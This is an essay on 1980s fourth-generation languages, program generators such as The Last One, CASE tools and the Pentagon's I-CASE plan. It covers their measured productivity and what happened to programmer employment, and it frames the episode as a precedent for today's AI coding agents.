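# Fourth-generation languages, CASE tools and the 1980s promise of software without programmers, as a precedent for AI coding agents

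## What was promised, 1979 to 1985

From the 1970s onward, vendors sold fourth-generation languages, program generators and CASE tools as ways to build applications with less conventional programming. In a fourth-generation language (4GL), which is usually tied to a database, the user mainly states the result they want and the system works out the steps. With a program generator, the user enters a design through menus or answers to questions, and the generator produces the code. CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, which support or automate one or more stages of building software, became prominent only later in the 1980s.

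Some authors and vendors said that fourth-generation languages and CASE tools would let people build software without programmers. The best-known version of this claim is the title of consultant James Martin's 1982 book, *Application Development Without Programmers* (some citations give 1981). AI coding agents, which take an instruction in ordinary language and then write, run, test and change code over many steps, have revived discussion of the episode. Several of the best-known writers of the time did not forecast the end of the programmer's job, although people who doubt that agents will replace software engineers often cite the 1980s as a time when that forecast failed.

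### The backlog

In 1980 most large organisations ran their computing through a data processing (DP) department. A manager who wanted a new report or system asked the department for it. Analysts wrote a specification, programmers coded it in a language such as COBOL, and the department added the finished program to those it already maintained. Software that users had requested but the department had not yet built was called the application backlog.

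*'Programming' by End Users* (1981), an issue of the American computing managers' newsletter EDP Analyzer prepared by Barbara McNurlin, found that users waited months or even years for custom systems, and that the wait was lengthening. Companies could not easily hire more staff, because demand for programmers, analysts and database specialists exceeded supply, and the shortage had pushed up salaries and staff turnover. Maintenance also took up much of the time of the staff they had. When IBM Canada began to experiment with a different approach in 1974, its information systems division was spending 70 per cent of its time on existing programs, according to the following month's issue, *Supporting End User Programming* (1981).

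Hardware meanwhile was getting cheaper. In November 1981 the British magazine *Practical Computing* (IPC Electrical Electronic Press, 1981) carried an advertisement for a small-business microcomputer with screen, keyboard and disk drive at £1,600. In a letter in the same issue, the editor of *The Solicitor's Practice* doubted that anyone would write a full accounts and time-recording system for solicitors for less than £100,000. A law firm might well have needed a bigger machine than the one advertised, but the software would still have cost many times more than the hardware.

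### Procedural and non-procedural languages

By convention, the first generation of programming languages is machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. The second is assembler, which gives those instructions readable names. COBOL, FORTRAN and BASIC belong to the third, in which one statement stands for many machine instructions and a compiler or interpreter translates it. FOCUS, RAMIS II and NOMAD, all on sale by 1981, came to be called fourth-generation languages, though McNurlin called such products "data management systems".

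A COBOL programmer still tells the computer how to do the work step by step, which makes COBOL a procedural language. In a non-procedural language the user states the result. A small report request shows the difference. Suppose that a personnel manager wants the name and salary of everyone in department 301 who earns between 15,000 and 20,000 dollars. In COBOL the programmer first describes the layout of the employee file and of the printed line, and then writes out a procedure along these lines:

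1. Open the employee file and the printer.
2. Print the headings and set the line count to zero.
3. Read the next employee record. If there are no more, go to step 8.
4. If the department is not 301, go back to step 3.
5. If the salary is 15,000 or less, or 20,000 or more, go back to step 3.
6. Move the name and salary to the print line and print it.
7. Add one to the line count. If the page is full, start a new page, print the headings and reset the count. Go back to step 3.
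8. Close the file and stop.

In the style of FOCUS the whole request is:

```
TABLE FILE EMPLOYEE
PRINT NAME SALARY
IF DEPARTMENT EQ 301
IF SALARY GT 15000
IF SALARY LT 20000
END
```

The computer still has to open the file, loop through the records and start new pages, but the supplier of FOCUS has already written the code for that. The file description is already in the system's dictionary. To sort the list by salary, the manager adds one line, BY SALARY, whereas the COBOL programmer has to add a sort and make the loop read the sorted file. IBM's Query By Example went further and required no written statement. The user saw a blank table with the field names as column headings, typed 301 under "department" and the limits under "salary", and marked the columns to print.

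The saving depends on the request resembling one the supplier foresaw. For more unusual requests, most of these products had control commands such as IF and DO that let users write quite complex logic, and many had a link to COBOL or BASIC for the parts the 4GL could not express. Users who relied on these features were programming in the ordinary sense. A short statement could also take the machine a long time to run. One vendor told EDP Analyzer that it saw many inefficient user programs, some of which needed a professional to tune them.

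### End users as developers

An end user is a person who uses a computer system for their own work and is not a computing professional. In *End Users as Application Developers*, Ephraim McLean (1979), of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that such people could build some of their own systems. Demand for new systems far exceeded what data processing departments could supply, and a massive expansion of their staff did not look feasible. One remedy was to make the professionals more productive, which had already met with "a fair measure of success". The other was to let users write and change their own applications without a programmer as middleman. This would relieve the departments of both building those applications and maintaining them.

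McLean proposed to eliminate the programmer's part in certain transactions. McLean argued from the premise that there were too few programmers for the work, and the argument would be pointless if there were too many.

Dart Industries, the owner of Tupperware and Duracell, was one of the companies EDP Analyzer visited to see the idea in practice. Dart kept ten years of monthly results for its operating companies in a database. Two people in financial analysis met most requests for figures by running report programs written by the 60-person information systems staff. But more and more requests called for new programs, which the staff could not write fast enough. In mid-1980 Dart installed FOCUS. Three employees learned it thoroughly, connected it to the database, wrote twenty standard reports and devised a course for their colleagues that took three mornings and an afternoon. By the time of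 McNurlin's article, about 25 people had taken the course, and each had left with a new report program of their own.

Dart's professionals also used FOCUS. After a merger with Kraft, headquarters in Chicago wanted a set of financial statements that a manager had been calculating by hand and faxing. One programmer and the manager automated the job in less than a week. The department said it could now spend more time on complex systems, so nobody at Dart appears to have seen the tool as a reason to employ fewer programmers.

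It is a favourable case, and its users were not typical. Dart deliberately trained people with computer experience first. The vice president at the publisher Scholastic who built a sales-reporting system in NOMAD in under a week had previously run the company's data processing. McNurlin also looked only at companies that had chosen to encourage end-user programming, not at any that had tried it and given up. The cases are good evidence that a capable person with a well-organised database could produce reports in a 4GL. They are much weaker evidence about clerks with no computing background, or about systems such as payroll.

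No one in this debate proposed handing payroll to end users, either. McNurlin reported that she had not heard a single proponent suggest that users should take over the larger and more complex applications, which were work for the programming staff. Much of what users built themselves had never been on a backlog list, because the data processing department thought it too specialised or too trivial.

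The claims for professional use of the tools were bolder. Roger Sisson of Mathematica, whose firm sold RAMIS II, said that users could produce ad hoc reports about forty times faster than by going through a programmer, and that professionals could write complete complex systems in a fifth to a tenth of the usual time. Those were a seller's figures, but McNurlin reported one case consistent with them. At the insurer Lincoln National Life, the data processing department had estimated that an accounting system would take sixteen work-months to build in COBOL. While that project went ahead, one of its programmers built a working prototype in two weeks with a non-procedural language called INFO. The accounting department used the prototype for three weeks, asked for changes and got them, and preferred it to the COBOL version when that arrived.

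Some people at the time expected the new tools to shrink application backlogs, but McNurlin thought backlogs "could easily grow", since users who got more from the computer would want more. Sisson expected that a company able to build five or ten applications in the time one used to take might need five to fifteen times as much computing power.

### Martin's argument from scarcity

Martin's book gave the idea its slogan. Simon Willison (2025) reproduced passages from its preface in a blog post, *Application development without programmers*. In them, Martin argued that computers had been getting cheaper for years and now cost less than people, while the number of programmers per computer was shrinking fast. Most computers would therefore have to work "at least in part without programmers".

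Martin's argument is about the number of programmers per computer, which can fall even as the number of programmers rises. If the number of programmers doubles while the number of computers grows tenfold, there are a fifth as many programmers per computer. His conclusion follows from the boom in computers and does not depend on any programmer losing a job. The qualification "at least in part" also allows for some programmer involvement on machines that do without programmers most of the time.

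The argument assumes that each computer needs its own programs. Only then is a low ratio of programmers to computers a problem, because a package that one team writes can run on thousands of machines. In 1981 the assumption was reasonable for large companies, where most applications were still custom-built, as EDP Analyzer noted. It was already less reasonable for small firms. The solicitors' editor who put the price of a bespoke system at £100,000 added that some 24 suppliers offered ready-made ones.

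Martin wrote that the new languages would change the whole of DP development and the nature of many people's work in it, from the DP manager to the junior programmer. He expected programmers to instinctively resist some of his methods. EDP Analyzer had found the same resistance and attributed it to programmers' fear that the tools would make them less marketable.

### The Last One

The most extravagant promise of the period came from two men outside the industry. In 1974 David James bought a Wang computer to help run a business, but its software package did not quite do what he needed. Wang quoted a high price to change it, so he took up programming in BASIC himself. Scotty Bambury, who ran a tyre business in the west of England, had a similar experience with his supplier a few years later. Together they produced a program generator for microcomputers called The Last One. David Tebbutt (1981)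 described it in *The Last One*, an article in the February issue of *Personal Computer World*, the British magazine he edited.

The Last One first prompted the user for the name and size of each file, then for the name, length and type of every field in a record.

Next the user entered the design of the program. The Last One called this a flowchart, though it looked more like the list of notes a programmer might jot down before starting. The user built it line by line from menus, with options such as "Input from console" and "unconditional branch to". Tebbutt gave the example of a program that takes orders. It asks the operator for the details, finds a record in one file by a key such as the customer number, multiplies quantity by value and works out the tax. It then updates the record, adds the transaction to a second file, and repeats the process until the operator answers "no".

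A list like that leaves out most of the detail a computer needs. The Last One therefore prompted the user for the rest: which fields the operator should type in, which field to search on, where each branch should lead and what the arithmetic was. Tebbutt (1981) added in *Development of The Last One*, an April conference paper, that the program also checked the finished flowchart for completeness and logic, and kept prompting the user if it found a fault.

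From then on it worked without help. It wrote two versions of the program in BASIC, one that followed the user's structure and one rearranged for efficiency, then ran both to compare them and stored the better one.

The Last One kept the design as well as the code, so a user could alter the flowchart, answer a few more questions and get a new program. If the user changed the layout of a file, it regenerated every program that used the file. This addressed the complaint that had prompted both men to start, the cost of changing software. The earliest versions had combined pre-written modules. Version seven, in September 1980, was the first to generate its own BASIC, and version eight, soon afterwards, added the automatic regeneration.

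Tebbutt reported that the software produced about 100 lines of BASIC in around five minutes on James's computer, which had a fast hard disk. Most of the programs he had seen for the February article were 100 to 200 lines long and took five or six minutes. These times exclude thinking out the design and keying it in. He also called the programs "absolutely bug free", by which he meant that if one did not work properly, the cause would be a logic fault in the design, which the user would have to find and correct. He based these claims on what he saw in sessions with the software's author. At a later demonstration in mid-1981, James was still the only person to operate the prototype.

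The Last One was in one respect more conventional than FOCUS, because its flowchart was procedural. The user set the pointer to the start of the file, tested for the end of it and directed the branches, much as the COBOL programmer does in the salary report, but did not have to write those steps in correct BASIC. James and Bambury hoped that a later version would ask people what they needed and then design the program itself. Tebbutt thought that, in the meantime, the natural buyers were system designers and analyst-programmers.

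### What the promoters said about jobs

James said he chose the name because this was the last program a human would need to write. In its advertising, the company told readers that they would never need to buy another program and announced the end of programming as they knew it. No other claim of the period comes as close to predicting that programmers would become redundant.

Tebbutt, who was as enthusiastic about the product as anyone, opened with its name but did not predict what the name implied. He thought that people in data processing who failed to adapt might lose their jobs, and that anyone who only turned other people's designs into code would have to change jobs. But he expected market growth to more than make up for this. Users would try to computerise things they would never have considered at the old prices, and people who had put off buying a computer because they lacked software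 would now buy one. The result would "improve the employment prospects for data processing professionals".

Martin took the growth in computers as given and asked who would program them, whereas Tebbutt thought that cheap software would itself cause the growth. Tebbutt's forecast depends on how strongly demand responds to a fall in price, and he had no figures for that. Both men expected more computing work, and neither predicted mass unemployment among programmers.

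### Reception and disappearance

The Last One was about to go on sale at the end of September 1981. The November issue of *Practical Computing* carried a sceptical editorial on whether program generators could take over from programmers. The writer said it seemed reasonable to ask for something that generates high-level language, since high-level languages generate assembler and assembler generates machine code, but argued that the number of things a person might want rises sharply at each level. A user would like to tell the computer to "Print Nicely", for example, but the computer would need information about paper sizes and about whether the user was a business person, who would like two decimal places, or a scientist, who would like none or sixteen.

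According to the IPC Electrical Electronic Press editorial, The Last One and its rivals kept to business programs, which are all much alike: read a customer record, compare the debt with the credit rating, send a stern letter. A generator could save time on such programs, but the user still had to decide exactly what the computer should do. It would therefore be little help to people who knew nothing about computing, and those who knew enough to use it might be just as happy to write the code themselves.

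The editorial also argued that N commands have N! possible relationships between them (120 for five commands, over 3.6 million for ten), so a richer language soon becomes unmanageable. This argument is much weaker than the point about "nicely", which does not depend on it. The formula counts every possible ordering, nearly all of which no one would want, and the same calculation would rule out COBOL. The writer allowed one exception, for the day when machines became as clever as people.

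In the same issue, David Watt reviewed a competitor, Genasys, a £1,000 generator from a Surrey accounting-software firm. He wrote that it did not pretend to be the definitive solution that The Last One's name implied. It was for computer dealers with some programming skill, who would generate a basic system and then edit the code. Watt set up a small personnel system in a few hours. The Last One was better designed in one respect. Watt found that Genasys could not amend a file definition once the user had created it, so the user had to live with any mistake or type the definition in again.

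The Last One was useful for straightforward business programs, but the claim in its name proved wrong. Generators of its type were poorly suited to games or word processors, and their output was usually slower and used more memory than code a programmer had written for the purpose. Several competitors were soon on sale for business microcomputers, and a few for home machines. The Last One was released for a number of computers, including the Apple IIe of 1983, and later fell out of use.

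## What the tools achieved in use, 1981 to 1995

In late 1984 and early 1985, David Flint of the consultancy Butler Cox gathered information on the use of fourth-generation languages at more than 70 installations in France, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, and calculated productivity figures from about 30 of them. The Butler Cox Foundation's *The Effective Use of System Building Tools* (1985) reports that with the best tools, such as FOCUS, Mapper and Linc, developers built systems four to 20 times as fast as they generally could in the third-generation languages COBOL and PL/1.

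### Four to 20 times as fast

Lines of code are a poor measure for such a comparison, because a 4GL program does the same job in fewer lines. The Foundation instead used function points, which Allan Albrecht of IBM had devised to measure how much a system does for its users, whatever language it is written in. The person measuring counts the inputs, outputs, inquiries and files that users see, and gives each a number of points according to its type and complexity. They then adjust the total by up to 35 per cent either way for factors such as whether the system runs in batch or online. A system of 1,000 function points would take 50,000 to 100,000 lines of COBOL.

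In COBOL and PL/1 projects from 1977 to 1983, developers averaged about 0.2 function points per person per day. The Foundation assumed that 0.35 was normal by 1985. With the advanced tools the rate was usually between 1.5 and 7.5, and dividing by 0.35 gives the range of four to 20 times. The assumption was cautious, since dividing by the measured average of 0.2 would have given 7.5 to 37.5 times.

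Productivity varied enormously between projects. FOCUS projects ranged from 1.5 to 9 function points per person per day, and projects in ADF, an IBM tool, from 0.2 to 15. The Foundation believed that the highest ADF figures came from applications that organisations had carefully chosen to suit the tool, and the lowest from a highly unsuitable application, where ADF was no faster than average COBOL.

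The most striking case was the Santa Fe Railway, where four people using Mapper, a product of the computer maker Sperry, took 17 months to build a system that handled the railway's yards among other functions. Meanwhile, up to 20 programmers spent two years writing an equivalent yard system in assembler, and the railway later replaced it with the Mapper system. The Mapper system took 68 person-months and the assembler system up to 480. But assembler is a second-generation language, so the gap would probably have been smaller if the larger team had used COBOL. By 1985 the Mapper system controlled the whole railway and served 2,200 terminals and printers, so such tools could handle large jobs too.

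At the Leamington Spa Building Society in Britain, three people using Linc took five months to build and install a system equivalent to about 70,000 lines of COBOL. By the Foundation's conversion rates, they produced roughly 2.7 to 5.3 function points per person per day, well within the range for advanced tools.

The figures probably still overstate the gains. The Foundation relied on focus groups, interviews and published case histories, and organisations with good results are more likely to keep figures and share them. Some of its members had rejected the tools or had given them up after building several systems. A well-chosen tool could achieve gains of four to 20 times on work that suited it, but the average buyer could not expect as much.

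### Limits and conditions

Members complained most often that the tools needed too much computing power, lacked features for recovery and security, and could not handle complex applications. The Foundation confirmed much of this. In early 1985 FOCUS could not recover transactions or files after a failure, a screen-building tool called UFO had poor security, and Mapper was unsuitable for large and complex databases such as a manufacturer's parts lists. FOCUS, RAMIS and NOMAD had begun as tools for end users on shared computers, for whom these features had mattered less. Developers could work around many of the gaps, for example by writing a security system in COBOL, but that took up some of the time the tools had saved.

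Most of the tools also used substantially more processor time and memory than COBOL. Whether this mattered depended on how heavily people used the system. In the Foundation's comparison of total costs, an integrated toolkit such as FOCUS was cheapest over any reasonable period when a system's yearly running costs were a fifth of the cost of developing it in COBOL. When they were four-fifths, COBOL became cheaper after three years.

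The gains also depended on a change in who did the work. With an integrated toolkit, the analyst could write the program instead of specifying it for a programmer, show users a working prototype and then correct it. The Foundation concluded that analysts and programmers had to merge into one job, and that many departments had missed the benefits because they used the new tools in the old way. Tools that kept the two jobs separate brought much smaller gains. The most advanced users of Maestro, a Philips workbench that helped programmers handle their text, gained only 10 to 20 per cent.

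Martin's phrase "without programmers" fairly described report writing, but not transaction processing such as handling orders. Managers could learn the reporting functions of FOCUS or Mapper in a few hours. But the Foundation doubted that even the most advanced tools would let ordinary users develop substantial transaction processing systems. The Santa Fe Railway had taught many of its users the necessary skills, but the Foundation thought this had turned them into programmers.

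### COBOL against two 4GLs

A much smaller comparison pointed the other way. Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, built the same application in COBOL and in two personal-computer tools, dBase III and PC/Focus. Both 4GL versions were shorter, but the COBOL version clearly performed better. It took longer to develop than the dBase III version but less time than the PC/Focus one.

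*IEEE Software*, which had carried "Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development", printed two objections to it later that year. Mresse (1988) questioned the experimental set-up and the conclusion, as Mresse understood it, that nobody needed 4GLs. Misra and Jalics replied that they had not suggested this, but would not accept a tool as a 4GL merely because it was labelled one. Sheidler (1988), from the maker of PC/Focus, offered a 31-line program for an application that, according to the article, needed a roundabout solution in PC/Focus. Misra and Jalics answered that they had tried the program and it did not work.

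These results conflict less with those of the Butler Cox Foundation than they seem to. The two largely agree on running speed. For development time, Misra and Jalics tested only one application, which evidently suited PC/Focus badly, much as the worst ADF project had suited ADF badly. The Foundation also counted all development work, including the analysis and specification that a 4GL could shorten. Most of that saving disappears when developers build one set application three times, because they already know what the program has to do. The experiment is good evidence that a 4GL could do worse than COBOL on the wrong problem, but a single case cannot show how often that happened.

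### How integrated CASE was meant to work

4GLs mainly helped people construct software. In the later 1980s vendors also promoted tools for the stages before construction. Front-end CASE tools supported analysis and design, usually with diagrams, while back-end tools such as code generators supported construction. Integrated CASE, or I-CASE, would join the two. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described one such scheme in *Defense Is Not Ready to Implement I-CASE Departmentwide* (1993). One tool would automate the analysis of requirements, another would help to design software that met them, and a third would generate code from the design. A central repository would pass information from tool to tool.

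For a mail-order firm, the work would go roughly like this:

1. An analyst draws a diagram of the things the firm keeps data about, such as customers and orders, and another of the processes that use the data.
2. The tool stores every item in the repository, with its name, its type and its links to other items.
3. A designer uses the same items to lay out the screens, files and program logic.
4. A generator reads the finished design and writes the program, often in COBOL, along with the database definitions.
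5. When the firm wants a longer customer number, someone changes it once in the repository and generates the affected programs again.

The Last One had kept its designs for the same reason. I-CASE extended the idea to large systems with many developers, who all had to describe the firm's data in the same way, which was hard to arrange. At CCHA Housing, a British housing association, each person built a separate model, and staff then had to combine them and sort out the duplicates.

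### CASE in practice

CCHA's experience comes from a later Butler Cox survey, *The Benefits of CASE* (Jones, 1991), which collected 80 questionnaires from 75 organisations in the firm's productivity-measurement service. Of the respondents, 88 per cent made some use of CASE, but it supported only 27 per cent of their development workload. Seventy per cent of the members found the benefits lower than they had expected.

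In the service's database of 862 projects, Jones also compared those that had used CASE tools with 507 that reported using none.

| Tools used | Projects | Function points per person-month | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any CASE tool | 320 | nearly 10% fewer | about 10% fewer |
| Analyst workbench (front-end), no 4GL | 8 | about 25% fewer | data on only 4 projects |
| Programmer workbench | 140 | fewer | close to average |
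| Code generator | 30 | at least 55% more | 35% fewer per function point |

Front-end tools made developers slower, while code generators made them faster. Jones inferred that CASE projects spent nearly 25 per cent more effort on functional design. Better designs might have made up for this later by making the software easier to maintain or better suited to the business's needs, but the database did not measure either directly.

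The comparison was observational, and the groups differed in other ways. CASE projects were about a third larger than the others and under more time pressure, which by itself tends to increase effort. The figure for front-end tools comes from only eight projects. The result for code generators is somewhat firmer because it comes from 30 projects and the effect is bigger, although only 14 of them had reported errors.

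Another 28 projects had combined an analyst workbench with a 4GL. Jones compared them with the eight that had used the workbench alone and estimated that 4GLs raised productivity by up to 60 per cent. That is far below the gain of four to 20 times that the same consultancy reported in 1985. The earlier research had concentrated on the best tools, often used by enthusiasts, whereas Jones used whatever projects members had recorded. The lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary department gained, though it too depends on those eight projects.

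CASE was also expensive. Generale Bank in Belgium was on course to spend nearly £900,000 over two years to equip and train 240 staff. Some organisations reported large gains. Yorkshire Water believed its productivity had risen sixfold with a front-end tool and an application generator. But Jones thought CASE multiplied the benefits of a good development process and could not make up for a bad one.

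### Tools left on the shelf

Many buyers hardly used the tools they had paid for. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, a 1992 article by Chris Kemerer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opens with the often-repeated claim that 70 per cent of CASE tools and techniques are never used a year after introduction. Another 25 per cent are used by only one group. Kemerer took both figures from another study, which the article does not name.

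Kemerer offered a possible explanation. People work more slowly while they learn a complicated tool, so the first projects cost more than they would have with the old methods. Managers who don't expect this are disappointed and drop the tool before its gains make up for the early losses. Kemerer cited an industry forecast that productivity would fall by 50 per cent for six months, return to its old level for the next six, and then rise to 30 to 50 per cent above it. On those figures, a team would lose three months' worth of output in the first half-year and break even 18 to 22 months after the start, so a manager who judged the tool after one year would see a net loss.

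But the forecast was a guess, and others put the turning point at six months to more than two years. Kemerer stressed that nobody had published data on the learning curve for CASE. Without it, a manager could not tell during a tool's first year whether the tool was good or bad.

Better evidence came from a four-year study that ended with data on 57 completed projects at large companies in the United States and Canada. Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer reported in *The effective use of automated application development tools* (1997) that CASE tools alone made little difference. Teams that heavily used both CASE tools and structured methods, which are formal procedures for analysis and design, performed 50 per cent better. The tools added to the confusion in teams that worked informally. Well-run teams may have been more likely to adopt both, but the pattern fits Jones's conclusion about good and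 bad processes.

### The Pentagon's retreat

The US Department of Defense had the most ambitious plan. In February 1992 it required I-CASE for all information systems that its military departments and agencies developed in-house. The contract could have been worth more than a billion dollars. The GAO examined the plan and found no agreed standard for connecting tools from different vendors, and no product that both supported every stage of development and worked with other vendors' tools. Vendors also hadn't published any controlled studies to support their productivity claims.

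The GAO also reported an estimate by industry experts that CASE failed in 80 per cent of the organisations that introduced it. The auditors took the figure from one of the department's own briefings, and it was not based on a count of failures. The department objected that the software engineering literature was full of articles about substantial gains. The GAO replied that it did not deny the tools could help, but that nobody had shown they did so consistently. It added that the department had said much the same in its own risk assessment.

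The Department of Defense had planned 28 pilot projects to promote I-CASE rather than test it, because officials expected it to work. In May 1993, a month before the GAO published its findings, the Deputy Secretary of Defense limited purchases to what the pilots needed. Logicon won a ten-year contract in April 1994.

In December 1995 the department abandoned the compulsory standard, according to *Defense drops bomb on lofty I-CASE plan* in the trade paper Government Computer News. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, said that continuing the programme as it stood would waste "critical dollars". Users had complained about the price of the tools and of the workstations needed to run them. Before Logicon could add a new product to the catalogue, the vendor also had to integrate it with Logicon's own environment and with the repository meant to connect the tools. IEF, a Texas Instruments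 product already widely used at the department, had not completed this process after nearly a year of effort. Staff could still buy individual CASE tools under the contract.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

Before most of this evidence existed, the computer scientist Fred Brooks, of the University of North Carolina, had given a reason to expect modest results. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulty lies in designing the data and algorithms, working out how they fit together, and testing that design. Accidental difficulty lies in expressing the design in a programming language and making it run on a particular machine. High-level languages had raised productivity at least fivefold by removing accidental difficulty, but each such success leaves less of it for the next tool to remove. Brooks predicted that no single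 development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. Even eliminating all accidental work would not be enough unless it took more than nine-tenths of total effort.

A simple formula extends this argument to a tool that speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that the whole job used to take one unit of time, that the tool affects a share c of it, and that it makes this share k times faster. The rest still takes 1 − c, and the affected part now takes c/k, so

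speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

If coding is a quarter of the work and becomes ten times faster, the new total is 0.75 + 0.025 = 0.775 of the original, so the whole job gets done only 1.29 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would raise that to only 1.33. Brooks's nine-tenths comes from the same formula. If a share c of the work is cut to no time at all, the speed-up is 1/(1 − c), which reaches ten only when c is 0.9.

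The 4GL results of 1985 are compatible with this because the tools affected much more than coding. A fourfold gain requires a tool that affects at least three-quarters of the work, and a 20-fold gain at least 95 per cent. At the Foundation's assumed rate for COBOL, one function point took 20 hours, of which specification could take up to eight and documentation typically took two to six. With an advanced tool, the entire function point took between one and five hours. Much of the saving must therefore have come from specifications and documents that nobody had to write any more, because the analyst built a prototype and showed it to the users. Brooks recommended rapid prototyping as a way to attack the essential part of the work. The supplier of the 4GL had also settled many design questions in advance.

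The formula is therefore only as accurate as the value of c. It holds the rest of the job fixed, but the most successful users of 4GLs reorganised that work once programming became quick.

Front-end CASE tools targeted analysis and design, where Brooks located the essential difficulty, but they mainly helped people record and check their decisions. An analyst still had to find out what the firm needed and enter it in the tool. Brooks also doubted that diagrams could capture software well, because a program has several structures at once, such as control flow, data flow and timing, and no single drawing can show them all.

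### What survived

The most successful survivor is SQL, a non-procedural language for databases that came out of IBM research in the 1970s and became an American standard in 1986. The personnel manager's request for the salaries in department 301 looks like this in SQL:

```
SELECT NAME, SALARY FROM EMPLOYEE
WHERE DEPARTMENT = 301
AND SALARY > 15000 AND SALARY < 20000
```

As with the FOCUS version, the system determines how to find the data for the SQL version. SQL is still the standard language of relational databases, though programmers write much of it and place it inside programs in other languages.

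Report writers did well too. By 1985 the Butler Cox Foundation saw reason to write a report or query in a conventional language only in exceptional circumstances, such as very heavy use or highly complex processing. Business users still build reports from menus of fields, usually on a database that professionals maintain. Code generators were the only kind of CASE tool that Jones encouraged with few reservations, and they outlasted the integrated environments. They are now mostly built into other development tools, and programmers use them to produce the repetitive parts of a system, such as database access and standard screens, before writing the rest themselves.

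## What happened to programmers' jobs, 1980 to 2026

The number of people working in computing in the United States roughly doubled in the 1980s, while vendors were selling 4GLs and CASE tools, and more than doubled again in the 1990s. The number of "computer programmers" also rose until about 2000, but has since fallen by half. Much of the disagreement about what the new tools did to programmers comes from treating these two counts as the same.

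### The official figures

| Year | All IT workers | Programmers | Systems analysts | Software developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 781,000 | over 300,000 | 306,000 (1984) | no category |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 559,000 (1995) | 860,000 (1995) | no category |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 689,000 | – | 707,000 |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | 429,000 | about 540,000 (2014) | 1.1 million (2014) |
| 2020 | – | 388,000 | – | – |
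| 2025 | about 6.8 million | 352,000 | 569,000 | 2.25 million |

The totals for all IT workers are the easiest to compare over time. IT workers made up 0.8 per cent of the US labour force in 1980 and about 4 per cent in 2025. The totals up to 2010 come from *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016), for which the Census Bureau converted its older counts to 2010 occupational categories. The 2025 total adds up the computing occupations and their managers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, which uses slightly newer categories.

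The other columns combine several kinds of count, so small differences in them mean little. The 1980 figure for programmers comes from Fortune (2025). From 2000 onwards, the programmer figures cover only full-time employees and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, an annual series based on a household survey. The Bureau's series for software developers also starts in 2000, at 707,000. The 2025 figures for analysts and developers include part-time and self-employed people as well.

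The occupational categories also changed. The Census Bureau had three computing occupations in 1970, two in 1980 and 12 in 2010. Before 2000 it had no category for people who both designed and wrote software, and counted them as programmers or systems analysts. In 2000, as Beckhusen describes, it split the two existing occupations into eight, including "computer software engineers", the forerunner of today's software developers. The number of systems analysts also seems to fall so sharply between 1995 and 2014 because the 1995 category included computer engineers and scientists, many of whom were later classified elsewhere.

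Officially, a programmer turns other people's designs into code, then tests and corrects it. A developer finds out what users need and designs the software, and may write the code too or pass the design to a programmer. If an employer gives a programmer some design work and a new title, the statistics show one programmer fewer and one developer more, though nobody has lost a job. In 1985 the Butler Cox Foundation urged departments to merge the analyst's job with the programmer's, and "software developer" fairly describes the combined job. In *Computer Programmers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects some of the more skilled programming work to move to developers. But it also expects employers to automate repetitive programming, so some of the decline may be a real loss of work, though the totals can't show how much.

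Even for a single year, surveys differ widely on the number of programmers. In the household survey, about 381,000 people were working as programmers in 2025. Employers reported only 92,230 in May of that year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Most of the gap probably arises because people describe their own jobs in the household survey, while employers classify their staff in the employer survey. The employer survey also leaves out the self-employed, but they are far too few to explain a fourfold difference.

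### What forecasters expected

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation about ten years ahead. It projected that the number of programmers would rise 78 per cent, from 440,000 in 1984 to 782,000 in 1995, but the number rose only 27 per cent, to 559,000. It underestimated the growth in systems analysts, computer engineers and computer scientists, projecting a rise from 306,000 to 503,000 over the same period, when the actual number reached 860,000. Together, the two groups reached 1.42 million, about a tenth more than the 1.29 million projected.

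The Bureau had reasoned that as computers became cheaper, more versatile and easier to use, every industry would need more programmers. It later concluded that the same improvements had limited the number of programmers needed, because users, other computing professionals and automation had taken over many tasks that only programmers used to do. This misjudgement caused almost all the error in its projection. If the Bureau had known what proportion of each industry's staff would be programmers, the error would have been about 3 per cent instead of 40.

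So some of the shift from programmers to users that McLean had argued for in 1979 seems to have happened. It slowed the growth of programmers' employment, but that still grew slightly faster than total employment, which rose by 22 per cent. The number of typists fell from 922,000 to 662,000 over the same 11 years, as office workers got their own computers, although the Bureau had projected a small increase.

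The gloomiest well-known forecast came from Edward Yourdon, an American consultant who had helped to popularise structured methods. In *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* (1992), he predicted mass unemployment among American programmers, analysts and software engineers by the end of the decade. He expected them to lose their jobs to foreign competition rather than to software tools. Programmers in countries such as India cost far less, and he thought they could match or beat Americans on quality and productivity. Yourdon counted CASE tools among the remedies, along with better methods and software reuse, because Americans could justify their higher pay only by producing more.

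Four years later, Yourdon reversed the forecast in *Rise and Resurrection of the American Programmer* (1996). By then the personal computer market and the internet had created new kinds of work, and he thought American companies were good at quickly producing software that was good enough to sell. The second book was right about that decade, as the number of IT workers in the United States rose from 1.5 million in 1990 to 3.4 million in 2000. Between 2000 and 2010, the number of full-time programmers fell by 38 per cent. Offshoring, the end of the dot-com boom and the change in job titles may have contributed. AI coding tools cannot have contributed to this fall, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the total fall between 2000 and 2025.

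### Why faster tools need not cut jobs

In its 1985 report, the Butler Cox Foundation modelled how advanced tools would change the costs of a hypothetical computing department. At the start, the department spent 36 per cent of its budget on developing systems, 12 per cent on maintaining them and 52 per cent on running them. It replaced every system after five years.

In the first case, the department keeps the same number of developers and builds everything new with the advanced tools. Over five years it produces nearly four times as many systems as it would have in COBOL. Its total costs rise to more than 2.5 times their original level because it has more systems to run and each uses the computer less efficiently.

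Alternatively, the department builds only what it would have built in COBOL, and after five years its total costs are 24 per cent lower. All of this saving comes from employing fewer people in development and maintenance, and the Foundation pointed out that it depends on no longer paying staff who have no work. Development and maintenance originally took 48 per cent of the budget, so the saving implies that roughly half the jobs in them would go.

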